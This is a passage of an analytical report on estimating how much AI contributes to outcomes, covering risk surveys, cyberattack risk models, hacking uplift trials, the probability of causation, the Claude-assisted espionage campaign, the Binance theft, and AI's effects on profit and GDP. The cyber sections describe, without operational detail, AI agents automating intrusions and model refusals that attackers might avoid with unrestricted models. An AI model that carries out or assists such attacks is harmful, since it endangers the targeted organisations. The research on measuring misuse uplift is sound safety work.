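Researchers should ask for the baseline before the outcome with AI. A question such as "How many times faster are you?" produces a single number that doesn't show either one. Yu and colleagues could locate the error only because they had asked for the two times separately. For a forecast of risk, asking first about a world where AI stays at, say, its 2023 level would also prevent the confusion over what 0.3% includes.

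METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge the value of an employee's work more objectively than the employee does. It also suggests attaching real consequences to questions that are now hypothetical. The median respondent in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. People might answer more carefully if they had some chance of actually losing access.

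Scoring people on questions with known answers can show whose judgement to trust. Parry and colleagues ranked their panel on 12 such questions. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. This is useful evidence, but accuracy on questions about students in a laboratory does not guarantee accuracy about epidemics.

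Pooling estimates helps when people's errors are independent, because guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel out. It can't remove an error they share. In the Active Site survey, every group's median overestimated how well novices would do with AI. The pooled estimate also depends on which average is used. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.3%. The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert, while the median would still be 0.3% if that expert had answered 50%. Real forecasts can differ this widely, as in the panel's first forecasts of the outbreak risk, where the top quarter gave answers at least 200 times as high as the bottom quarter.

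Recording people's reasons can reveal that they were answering different questions. In a 2025 pilot described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight experts on AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would become that capable.

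The same groups remained far apart on what would follow. The experts gave a median of over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as a halving of world energy use in a year, and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Their written reasons help explain the gap. The experts generally took threefold progress to mean that AI could do almost anything a person can, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst. A follow-up survey that defined the scenario more precisely could show how much of the gap remains.

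### When judgement is the only method

Researchers can't rely on waiting for data to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Their estimates imply a 97% and an 86% chance, respectively, of ten years without one. Ten such years would therefore barely favour the first forecaster, although the two estimates differ by a factor of five. Researchers also can't run a trial, and there are too few past cases to fit a trend.

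Analysts can still break the judgement into parts and use data for some of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The paper estimates that this would raise the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. A review by six experts and five superforecasters produced similar medians.

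A laboratory trial could replace the assumed 10 percentage points with a measurement. Other parts of the estimate have to remain judgements, including how many capable people would want to attack and how far an epidemic would spread. The estimate of 12,000 deaths implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the added risk of 0.85 percentage points). If that average is ten times too high, so is the estimate.

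## How much of misuse risk, or of an attack, is due to AI?

A trial can show how much AI improves someone's chance of completing a task. The harm that people do with AI also depends on how many of them try and how much damage each success causes. A simple model multiplies the three:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × harm per success.

Suppose people attempt some kind of attack 20 times a year, with a 1% chance of success each time. The expected number of successes is 0.20 a year, or one every five years. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, as Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks, the expected number rises to 0.28 a year. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the expected number of successes rises to 0.57 a year, nearly three times the original figure.

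Trials measure only the middle term, the chance of success, because the researchers decide how many people take part and make sure that success harms nobody. A trial can therefore correctly find no uplift even when AI greatly increases harm. If AI leaves the chance of success unchanged but leads twice as many people to try, expected harm still doubles.

The terms also affect one another. Suppose the 20 extra attempts come from beginners who would not have tried without AI and who succeed only 0.5% of the time with it. Expected successes are then 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.38, almost double the original 0.20, but the average success rate across all 40 attempts falls slightly, to 0.96%. An analyst who tracked only the success rate of real attacks would miss the increase in expected successes.

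### A model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios this way, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, and measures harm in dollars.

Their baseline is a world where attackers have no AI, or none that helps them. They estimated it from case studies and crime statistics, mostly from the previous two or three years, when they think few attackers benefited from AI. These figures are uncertain too, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks.

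The model estimates an attack's chance of success by breaking it into the steps it requires and multiplying their probabilities, each conditional on the step before. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. An AI that raises one step to 90% increases the total to 11.7%, while one that raises every step to 70% increases it to 16.8%. Modest help at every step can therefore raise the chance of success more than a lot of help at one step, and a trial that covers a single step cannot detect that combined effect.

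Nine cybersecurity experts then judged how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular test problems. They judged only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, the judgments came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase was in phishing. Murray and colleagues divided the changes among the four factors using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. In the earlier example, where AI multiplied success by 1.42 and attempts by 2, the shares are 34% for success and 66% for attempts.

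No single factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The simulated experts reasoned that frequent attacks increase the risk of getting caught and need infrastructure that attackers may lack. They may have given the number of attempts too little weight. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports research suggesting that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks while the methods stay much the same.

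In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the model estimated that AI reduced expected harm. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other is a statistical artefact. For quantities such as losses, the model calculates the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the low, most likely and high baseline estimates of the loss from an attack are $1 million, $2 million and $51 million, which gives a mean of $10 million. If the estimates with AI are $2 million, $3 million and $4 million, the mean is $3 million. The most likely loss has gone up, but the mean has fallen by 70% because the second set of estimates leaves out the possibility of a disaster. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

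In the one scenario both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk model leaves out any improvement in defences, which AI may also bring about, and assumes that safeguards never stop an attacker from using an AI model. They call the added harm marginal risk, but their baseline contains no useful AI, so the estimates cannot be used to measure how much risk a new release adds beyond that from models attackers already have.

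### Trials of hacking with and without AI

Controlled studies could replace some of these judgements about the chance of success. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to leading AI models of 2025 and asked everyone to attempt three simulated attacks.

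Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so the floor effect described earlier applies to those results. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. The estimates were generally not statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, AI's main effect outside a trial might be to increase the number of people who try. The trial could not measure that, because everyone in it had already agreed to try. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, so attackers with unrestricted models might gain more.

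The trial's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two models from 2026, and it solved each one in under an hour with simple instructions, for less than $20 in total. Compared with the control group, which is still a valid baseline, this suggests that uplift on the harder challenges could now be close to 100 points for anyone who can install the software. But RAND did not repeat the trial with novices, and nobody was defending the target systems. AI has improved further since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built.

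A smaller trial did combine people with a recent AI agent for penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 participants by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to test identical networks.

With AI, 13 of 20 people got into the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of 20 without it. The risk difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 76 if we ignore the pairing. Participants with AI scored 66 on average for the weaknesses they found, compared with 27 for those without it, although someone working without AI got the highest score.

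The same AI scored 76 in a single run on its own, which was above the average of either group, but it never got into the internal network. A test of the AI alone would therefore have missed much of what it added to a human attacker. In the computer-based biology study, by contrast, the best model usually did better alone than novices did with its help.

AI may also affect the harm term. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 tested systems outside the permitted area, a total of 505 times. Two of the 20 people without AI did so, a total of 8 times. In a real attack, such lapses might damage systems the attacker never meant to touch, but researchers can't measure that harm on a test network, which has no victims.

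Results from competitions are harder to interpret. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, reports that among teams that attempted at least one challenge in its contest, 73.3% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill from the start.

### Would the attack have succeeded "but for" AI?

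After an attack, people ask a different question. They know that the attacker used AI and succeeded, and they want to know whether the attacker would have failed without it. This is the "but for" test of causation. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call the chance that the answer is yes the probability of necessity. It is also known as the probability of causation, and in the simplest case

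probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the risk ratio. With a ratio of 1.42, the probability is about 30%. For every 100 attackers who would have succeeded without AI, 142 succeed with it. The other 42 needed AI, and 42 / 142 ≈ 30%. The uncertainty carries over too. The interval around 1.42 ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the probability could be anywhere from zero to 62%.

The formula is exact if attackers with and without AI would otherwise have had the same chance of success, which random assignment ensures on average, and if AI never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded without it.

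If only the second condition fails, the formula gives a lower bound. In the laboratory example, where AI raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, this bound is 33%. But the totals would be the same if AI had misled all ten people who would have succeeded alone. Every success with AI would then have depended on it, and the true probability would be 100%. We cannot determine from a trial alone where between 33% and 100% the true probability lies.

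The formula can also give too high a figure if the first condition fails. Suppose the people who choose to use AI are more skilled than those who don't, and 12% of them would have succeeded without it. If 15% succeed with AI and AI never hinders anyone, the true probability is (15 − 12) / 15 = 20%. Comparing them with the less skilled people who don't use AI, 10% of whom succeed, would give (15 − 10) / 15 = 33%. Data on real attacks are open to this error because attackers choose their own tools.

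Courts have often required a risk ratio above 2, because the formula then gives a probability above 50%, which meets the legal standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl consider this rule cautious when the first condition holds, since the true probability may be higher. They also discuss Freedman and Stark's objection that population figures cannot account for everything specific to one person's case. Their answer is to use the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist. For cyberattacks, this means a ratio measured among novices should not be used to decide a case about professional hackers.

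The right ratio to use in the formula also depends on whether AI changes the number of attempts. The 30% figure applies to an attacker who would have tried anyway. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, expected successes rise to 2.84 times what they would be without AI, and 65% of them would not have happened without it. An investigator who knows that a group was already attacking similar targets before it had AI should use a figure closer to 30%.

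### When another tool would have served

The answer depends just as much on what else the attacker could have used. The table applies the formula to the laboratory example, with the penetration-testing trial for comparison.

| Comparison | Success without | Success with | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, compared with the internet alone | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| New model, compared with last year's model | 14% | 15% | 7% |
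| AI agent in the penetration-testing trial | 15% | 65% | 77% |

The first two rows can describe the same attack. There may be a 33% chance that the attacker needed some AI model, but only a 7% chance that they needed the newest one. If two equally good models were available, the probability that the attacker needed a particular one would be zero, as with the two fires described earlier, even if the attacker could not have succeeded without AI.

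In hacking, it is probably becoming harder to show that an attacker needed any particular AI model. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly worried about models cheaper than those at the frontier. As these models become more capable, attackers have more alternatives to choose from.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

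Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work of breaking in, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they breached only a few of these organisations.

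The evidence that the hackers used AI is strong, because Anthropic runs the model they used. But the 80% to 90% is the AI's share of the work, which doesn't show how much difference the AI made. It could have done that share even if the hackers would otherwise have carried out the same attack without it.

AI's share of the work would equal the probability of causation if staff time were the only limit on the number of targets, which is a strong assumption. If people did 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many organisations as by hand. Without AI, they would have reached only three to six of the 30 targets, so a randomly chosen one would have had an 80% to 90% chance of escaping attack.

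That estimate is probably too high. A state can assign more people to an operation it cares about, and a group with less capacity would presumably still have attacked its most valuable targets. Some of Claude's work may also have been unnecessary, in which case replacing it would have taken people less time than Claude's share of the work suggests. The calculation also covers only who was attacked. To estimate whether AI helped the hackers succeed once they had chosen a target, we would need to know how often a similar group succeeds against similar organisations without AI.

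The group's behavior after Anthropic intervened would be more informative. If its attacks became much rarer and stayed that way, Claude had probably mattered. If it soon returned to the same pace with another model, Claude had been replaceable, though AI in general might not have been. If it kept up the pace without any AI, AI had probably added little. Intelligence agencies may be able to observe this, but a company that has blocked the group's accounts sees much less.

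### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People linked the theft to AI before Binance had explained how it happened. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) appeared the day after the theft. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) described Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as blaming AI for the breach. But the remark it quotes, "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", is about hacking in general, so even if true, it isn't evidence that these hackers used AI.

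Binance published its first account of the attack on 3 November. According to Slashdot's summary, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), the hackers had spent months getting into Binance's systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's own internal AI tools.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, draws a different lesson from this account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. On 20 October, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools as part of reaching two more engineers' computers. Every other step was conventional, and Segal says that "none of it required a model". (His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has some interest in drawing attention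 to fake interviews.)

Segal's point is a good reason not to credit AI with the whole theft, but it doesn't answer the "but for" question. Although people can carry out each of those steps without AI, these hackers might still have used it, for example to make a fake employer more convincing, and might have failed without it. No public evidence shows that they used it. Records of similar attempts from before 2023 could show how often such methods worked without AI, but only if those records included failed attempts.

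The evidence that Binance's own tool contributed to the attack is better, because Binance reported it. The tool was necessary only if the hackers needed the two computers it helped them reach and couldn't have reached them another way. The hackers had already been at work for months and had used several other methods, so they could quite plausibly have found another route.

The internal tool also changes what "without AI" means. The espionage case should be compared with hackers who have no AI, but this step of the Binance theft should be compared with a Binance that has no such tool, or whose tool has tighter limits on what it can access. Better safeguards on public chatbots might have hindered the hackers in the espionage case, but they would not have stopped anyone from misusing a tool inside Binance.

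## How much of profit and economic growth is due to AI?

A company can look up its revenue from AI products and estimate the costs it saved by using AI, but neither figure measures how much less profit it would have made without AI.

Suppose a software company sells an AI assistant for $10 million a year. Of that, $4 million comes from customers who would otherwise have bought its older product, and running the assistant costs $3 million, so the assistant adds about $3 million to profit. The company's staff also use AI, and the hours they save are worth $5 million at their usual pay. But payroll falls by only $1 million, staff spend the rest of the saved time on work that earns nothing extra, and AI subscriptions cost $0.5 million. In total, AI raises profit by about $3.5 million, although the company can truthfully report $10 million of AI revenue and $5 million of time saved.

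### Denying AI to some customers

Companies that sell online can measure part of AI's contribution with a holdout test, in which they withhold an AI feature from a random group of customers and compare that group's spending with that of customers who have the feature. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised experiments of this kind at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. The table shows the five for which the retailer supplied detailed data.

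| AI feature | What the control group got | Extra sales per customer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no customer service was available | $1.31 to $1.64 |
| Search that works out what a query means | Basic translation of the query | $2.63 |
| Added product descriptions | The existing description, if there was one | $0.54 |
| Personalised marketing messages | Standard messages written by staff | $0.15 to $0.37 |
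| Titles for Google adverts | Titles written by people | No gain detected |

The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, by far the largest effect, but customers in its control group had nobody to ask. When the researchers compared AI backed by human staff with human agents alone, the gain per customer was about a fifth smaller. The effect of the product descriptions also depended on the baseline. Sales rose by 6.5% for products whose previous descriptions had fewer than 50 words, and did not rise significantly for the others.

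Fang and colleagues add up the four gains to get $4.63 to $5.18 per customer per year. This total probably overstates what AI earned from an average customer. They assume that a typical customer asks the chatbot something every two months, but the chatbot experiment included only people who had contacted customer service. The search experiment covered only Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the old system had served badly. The total also measures sales rather than profit, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. At a profit margin of 10%, $5 of extra sales brings in 50 cents of profit before the retailer pays for the AI.

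Holdout tests become harder to interpret once a business uses AI widely. By 2025 this retailer used generative AI in more than 60 applications, so a customer denied one of them would still encounter the others. For example, a chatbot and a better product description might each raise sales by 3% alone but by only 4% together, because they answer many of the same questions. Withholding one while keeping the other would then lower sales by about one point. Adding the results of two such holdout tests would give a total AI effect of 2%, while adding the results of testing each tool alone before the launch would give 6%.

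Denying every AI feature to the same small group of customers would solve this problem, but the company would have to keep a version of its shop that works without AI. If it has laid off its copywriters and no longer maintains the old search engine, the holdout group gets a worse shop than the one the company ran in 2022. The test then measures what the company would lose by removing AI now, which may be much more than AI has added.

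### What executives report

Most companies run no such tests on their business as a whole, so researchers ask executives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. That 37% had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44%. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant.

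PwC's *Turn insight into action* gives similar results from a survey of chief executives published in January 2026. Of those surveyed, 30% said AI had raised revenue, 26% said it had lowered costs, and 56% said they had seen neither benefit. These figures imply that about 12% had seen both.

Such surveys count the companies that noticed an effect but don't measure its size. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia to choose a range for AI's effect on their own firm's sales per employee. For the previous three years, 89% chose no effect. The average was a gain of 0.29%, but this counts every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5%, so it would be too low if a few firms had gained 30%.

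*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimates of how much AI raised labour productivity in 2025, both from a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs. When asked directly, the executives gave an average answer of 1.8%. They were also asked how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, from which the gain can be calculated. If AI raised revenue by 0.5% and cut staff by 0.1%, for instance, revenue per employee rose by about 0.6%. The gains calculated this way were smaller, at about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, and 0.8% in high-skill services and finance.

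Baslandze and colleagues think the difference arises mainly because revenue lags and does not yet reflect better quality. That is plausible, but executives may also overestimate productivity, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The finance chiefs expected the gains implied by their revenue and staffing to roughly double in 2026, so data for that year could help decide between these explanations.

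Like the surveys, firm-level studies based on records, such as Chen and Stratton's, find that large gains in a task often lead to smaller gains for the whole business. None of these studies measures profit directly, and comparing the profits of firms with and without AI would be misleading. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so AI users would probably earn more even if AI did nothing for them. McKinsey's advice to copy its "high performers", which redesign their work around AI, has the same weakness, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

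### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Some companies present job cuts as evidence that AI is saving them money. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news item about the same report. From January to November they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

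AI's share of announced cuts rose from 5% to 21% in a year, partly because cuts for all other reasons fell by half, from about 1.1 million to 550,000. Employers may also have begun to cite AI for cuts they would once have blamed on restructuring. The totals don't show how often this happened, because about half of the fall in other cuts came from the government sector alone.

A company has reason to attribute job cuts to AI whether or not AI caused them, because investors may prefer to hear about automation than about falling sales. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment. Those cuts would not have happened without AI, but AI is not doing the work of the people who lost their jobs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast that a plan for AI-related cuts must specify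 the work that AI changes. An outsider could then check whether the company still needed people for that work a year later.

The announcements describe plans, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Plans may also lead to fewer job cuts than expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half as many reported a reduction in 2026.

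Layoff counts also leave out people whom companies never hire. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed British firms, and those that expected AI to reduce employment said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. This matches the pattern among young workers in the American payroll data. So a layoff count can overstate the number of jobs that AI replaced and still miss most of the jobs it prevented.

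Reported job losses from AI are so far small relative to the whole labour market. CFi.CN reports 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023, or about 0.13% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put AI's effect on employment at −0.09% over three years. The two figures are similar, but both rely on employers' own accounts.

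### When one firm's gain is another's loss

Suppose a company adopts AI and gains $10 million in profit, $8 million of which comes from customers it takes from its only rival. The rival loses $8 million. A researcher who uses the rival as the comparison group will find an effect of

10 − (−8) = 18,

while the industry as a whole has gained 10 − 8 = 2. Economists call this kind of spillover business stealing. The estimate is too high even for the adopter, because AI has pushed down the comparison group's profit.

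With more rivals, the comparison gets closer to the adopter's true gain but still overstates the industry's. If eight rivals lose $1 million each, comparing the adopter with the average rival gives 10 − (−1) = $11 million, close to the adopter's true gain of $10 million. But the industry's gain is still $2 million. Multiplying the $11 million by the number of firms would badly overstate the gain if all of them adopted AI, since they can't all take customers from one another.

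The retailer's experiments have this limitation too. Customers with AI features spent more on its site, but they might otherwise have spent some of that money at other shops. Fang and colleagues note that if AI adoption spreads across the industry, stronger competition could offset the gains.

One company's cost saving can also be another's loss. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it build its own. If a company cancels a $100,000 subscription and spends $30,000 on a replacement, it saves $70,000. If the supplier had been spending $20,000 to serve this customer, the supplier loses $80,000 in profit, and the two companies together are $10,000 worse off.

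Share prices can help to estimate the profits that investors expect from AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Eisfeldt and colleagues on the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI gained 5% in value relative to other firms. But some of that difference could come from investors expecting the other firms to lose business. To estimate the gain for a whole industry, researchers need its total profits, ideally in several regions where firms adopted AI at different times.

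### When the gain goes to customers

Even a gain that takes nothing from rivals may not last as profit. For example, if a firm sells an item for $100 and AI cuts the cost of making it from $80 to $70, the firm at first earns an extra $10 per item. Once its rivals have AI as well, competition pushes the price down to $90 and the firm's profit per item back to $20.

| Who has AI | Price | This firm's cost | This firm's profit per item |
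|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Only this firm | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Every firm | $90 | $70 | $20 |
| Every firm except this one | $90 | $80 | $10 |

When every firm has AI, this firm's profit is $20 an item, the same as before any firm had it. An executive who compares the accounts with those of earlier years will conclude that AI had no effect. But giving up AI now would halve the profit, so AI is worth $10 an item to the firm when it decides whether to renew the contract. Across the industry, AI adds nothing to profit, and customers save $10 on every item.

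This could be one reason why more companies in the McKinsey survey use AI widely but no more of them report higher earnings, though disappointing tools would produce the same result. How the gains are split between firms and customers depends on how hard firms compete. AI suppliers can also take a share by charging more, and about a fifth of the McKinsey respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

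Falling prices also lower productivity figures based on revenue, such as those of Baslandze and colleagues. If AI lets each worker make 15% more items and the price drops by 10%, revenue per worker rises by only 3.5%. National statisticians try to correct for price changes, but this is hard when AI also changes the quality of what people buy.

### Fogel's railways

For a whole country, transfers between firms and customers cancel out, and what remains is the benefit of having the technology at all. The economic historian Robert Fogel proposed a way to estimate this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had thought railways indispensable to American growth. Fogel asked instead how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods by the next-best means, chiefly canals, rivers and wagons. He called the difference the social saving:

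social saving = (unit cost of the next-best method − unit cost with the technology) × quantity.

He included the costs of slower transport, such as the extra stocks merchants would have needed when canals froze. For farm products, the saving came to a few per cent of national output at most. That is a lot for one invention, but far less than you would expect from something called "indispensable".

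The estimated social saving from AI depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a country uses AI to translate 100 million pages a year at $1 a page. The social saving is $1.9 billion a year if the alternative is human translators at $20 a page, but only $200 million if it is older translation software with a human editor at $3 a page.

Even $200 million is too high, because people would order fewer translations at $3 a page. If they would order 40 million pages at that price, and demand grows steadily as the price falls, the benefit is $2 × (40 million + 100 million) / 2 = $140 million. The same problem arose earlier, when METR's engineer valued her new tasks at the time they would have taken without AI.

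Fogel's critics objected that, besides moving the same goods more cheaply, railways created larger markets, which encouraged bigger factories and new industries. An estimate of AI's social saving would similarly leave out most of the value of a new drug or mathematical method that nobody would have found without AI.

### Did AI investment drive American growth?

In September 2025 the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of the year. These categories include a lot of equipment and software that has nothing to do with AI, and the national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the figure does not show that the economy would hardly have grown without AI.

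Imports are a larger problem. Gross domestic product (GDP) is

consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. Counting only the investment would overstate AI's contribution to GDP by $60 million. Subtracting imports matters because AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to a Minneapolis Fed study reported by Fortune (2026).

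Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), an unsigned compilation, lists an estimate by the research firm MRB Partners that AI contributed about 0.9 percentage points of growth in 2025, or 40% of the total. After subtracting imports, this falls to 0.4 or 0.5 points. The compilation also lists a Goldman Sachs estimate of about zero. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that AI investment accounted for well under half of growth that year.

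Federal Reserve economists estimate a larger share for the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by their estimate, AI-related spending added 0.73 points to annualised growth of 2.1%, or about 35% of it. That figure already subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Without the subtraction, AI's contribution would have looked like more than half of growth. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) gives a similar share for the same quarter, 0.63 out of 1.6 points.

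AI's estimated contribution to growth can even be negative in some quarters. TMGM's *US GDP* cites a TD Securities estimate that AI-related activity lowered annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 by almost 0.6 percentage points, because computer and chip imports rose so much. Importing a server cannot lower GDP by itself, since the server is also counted as investment or inventory. The estimate is probably negative because the calculation subtracted some imports but left out the matching purchases, for example of equipment that companies had not yet installed.

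Official figures may also miss some of what AI companies produce. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The bank calculated that measured GDP included only $45 billion of this, or 0.1 points a year.

### What would the money have done otherwise?

These estimates break down the growth that happened, but they don't measure how much the economy would have grown without AI. TD Securities came closer by estimating that US fixed investment would have fallen by 1.3% in the last quarter of 2025 without the AI boom, instead of rising by 2.6%. This assumes that nobody would have spent the money on anything else. If other projects would have replaced half of the AI investment, fixed investment would have risen by about 0.65% without the boom.

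Some replacement is likely, because data centres compete with other projects for loans, electricians and power. Furman noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have allowed more growth elsewhere. Replacement is also more likely when unemployment is low. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for October 2026, so the builders of a cancelled data centre might soon have found other jobs.

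Omissions can also make an estimate of AI's contribution too low. Econbrowser calls the Fed estimate a "mechanical decomposition" that ignores efficiency gains in other sectors and the effect of rising share prices on household wealth. If AI has made people's shares more valuable and they spend more as a result, some of the growth in consumption is also due to AI.

The answer also depends on which world without AI is used for comparison. If American companies had built the same data centres in Canada, the United States would have lost the construction work but could still have used the AI. If nobody had invented the technology, the United States would have lost both. Fogel's approach does not count the cost of a data centre as a benefit. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether it later helps to cure a disease or is never used, so investment figures are a poor measure of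 how useful AI is.

### What growth accounting can isolate

To study usefulness, economists look at productivity. Growth accounting divides the growth of output into parts:

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × growth in hours worked + growth in total factor productivity.

α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and total factor productivity is whatever growth remains unexplained. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, with α at one third. Capital contributes 1.33 points and hours 0.67, which leaves 1 point for total factor productivity.

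If AI equipment accounts for one of the four points of capital growth, it contributes 0.33 points to economic growth. Statisticians can estimate this contribution if they can tell which equipment is for AI and how fast it loses value. But growth accounting can't separate any improvement in how well people work with AI from better management, busier factories and errors in the data, because all of these are included in the unexplained 1 point.

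The remainder can also be too low in the early years. Employees who spend months reorganising their work around AI add to the hours worked, but statisticians count no output from that effort until later. GDP also largely excludes the value people get from using a free chatbot at home.

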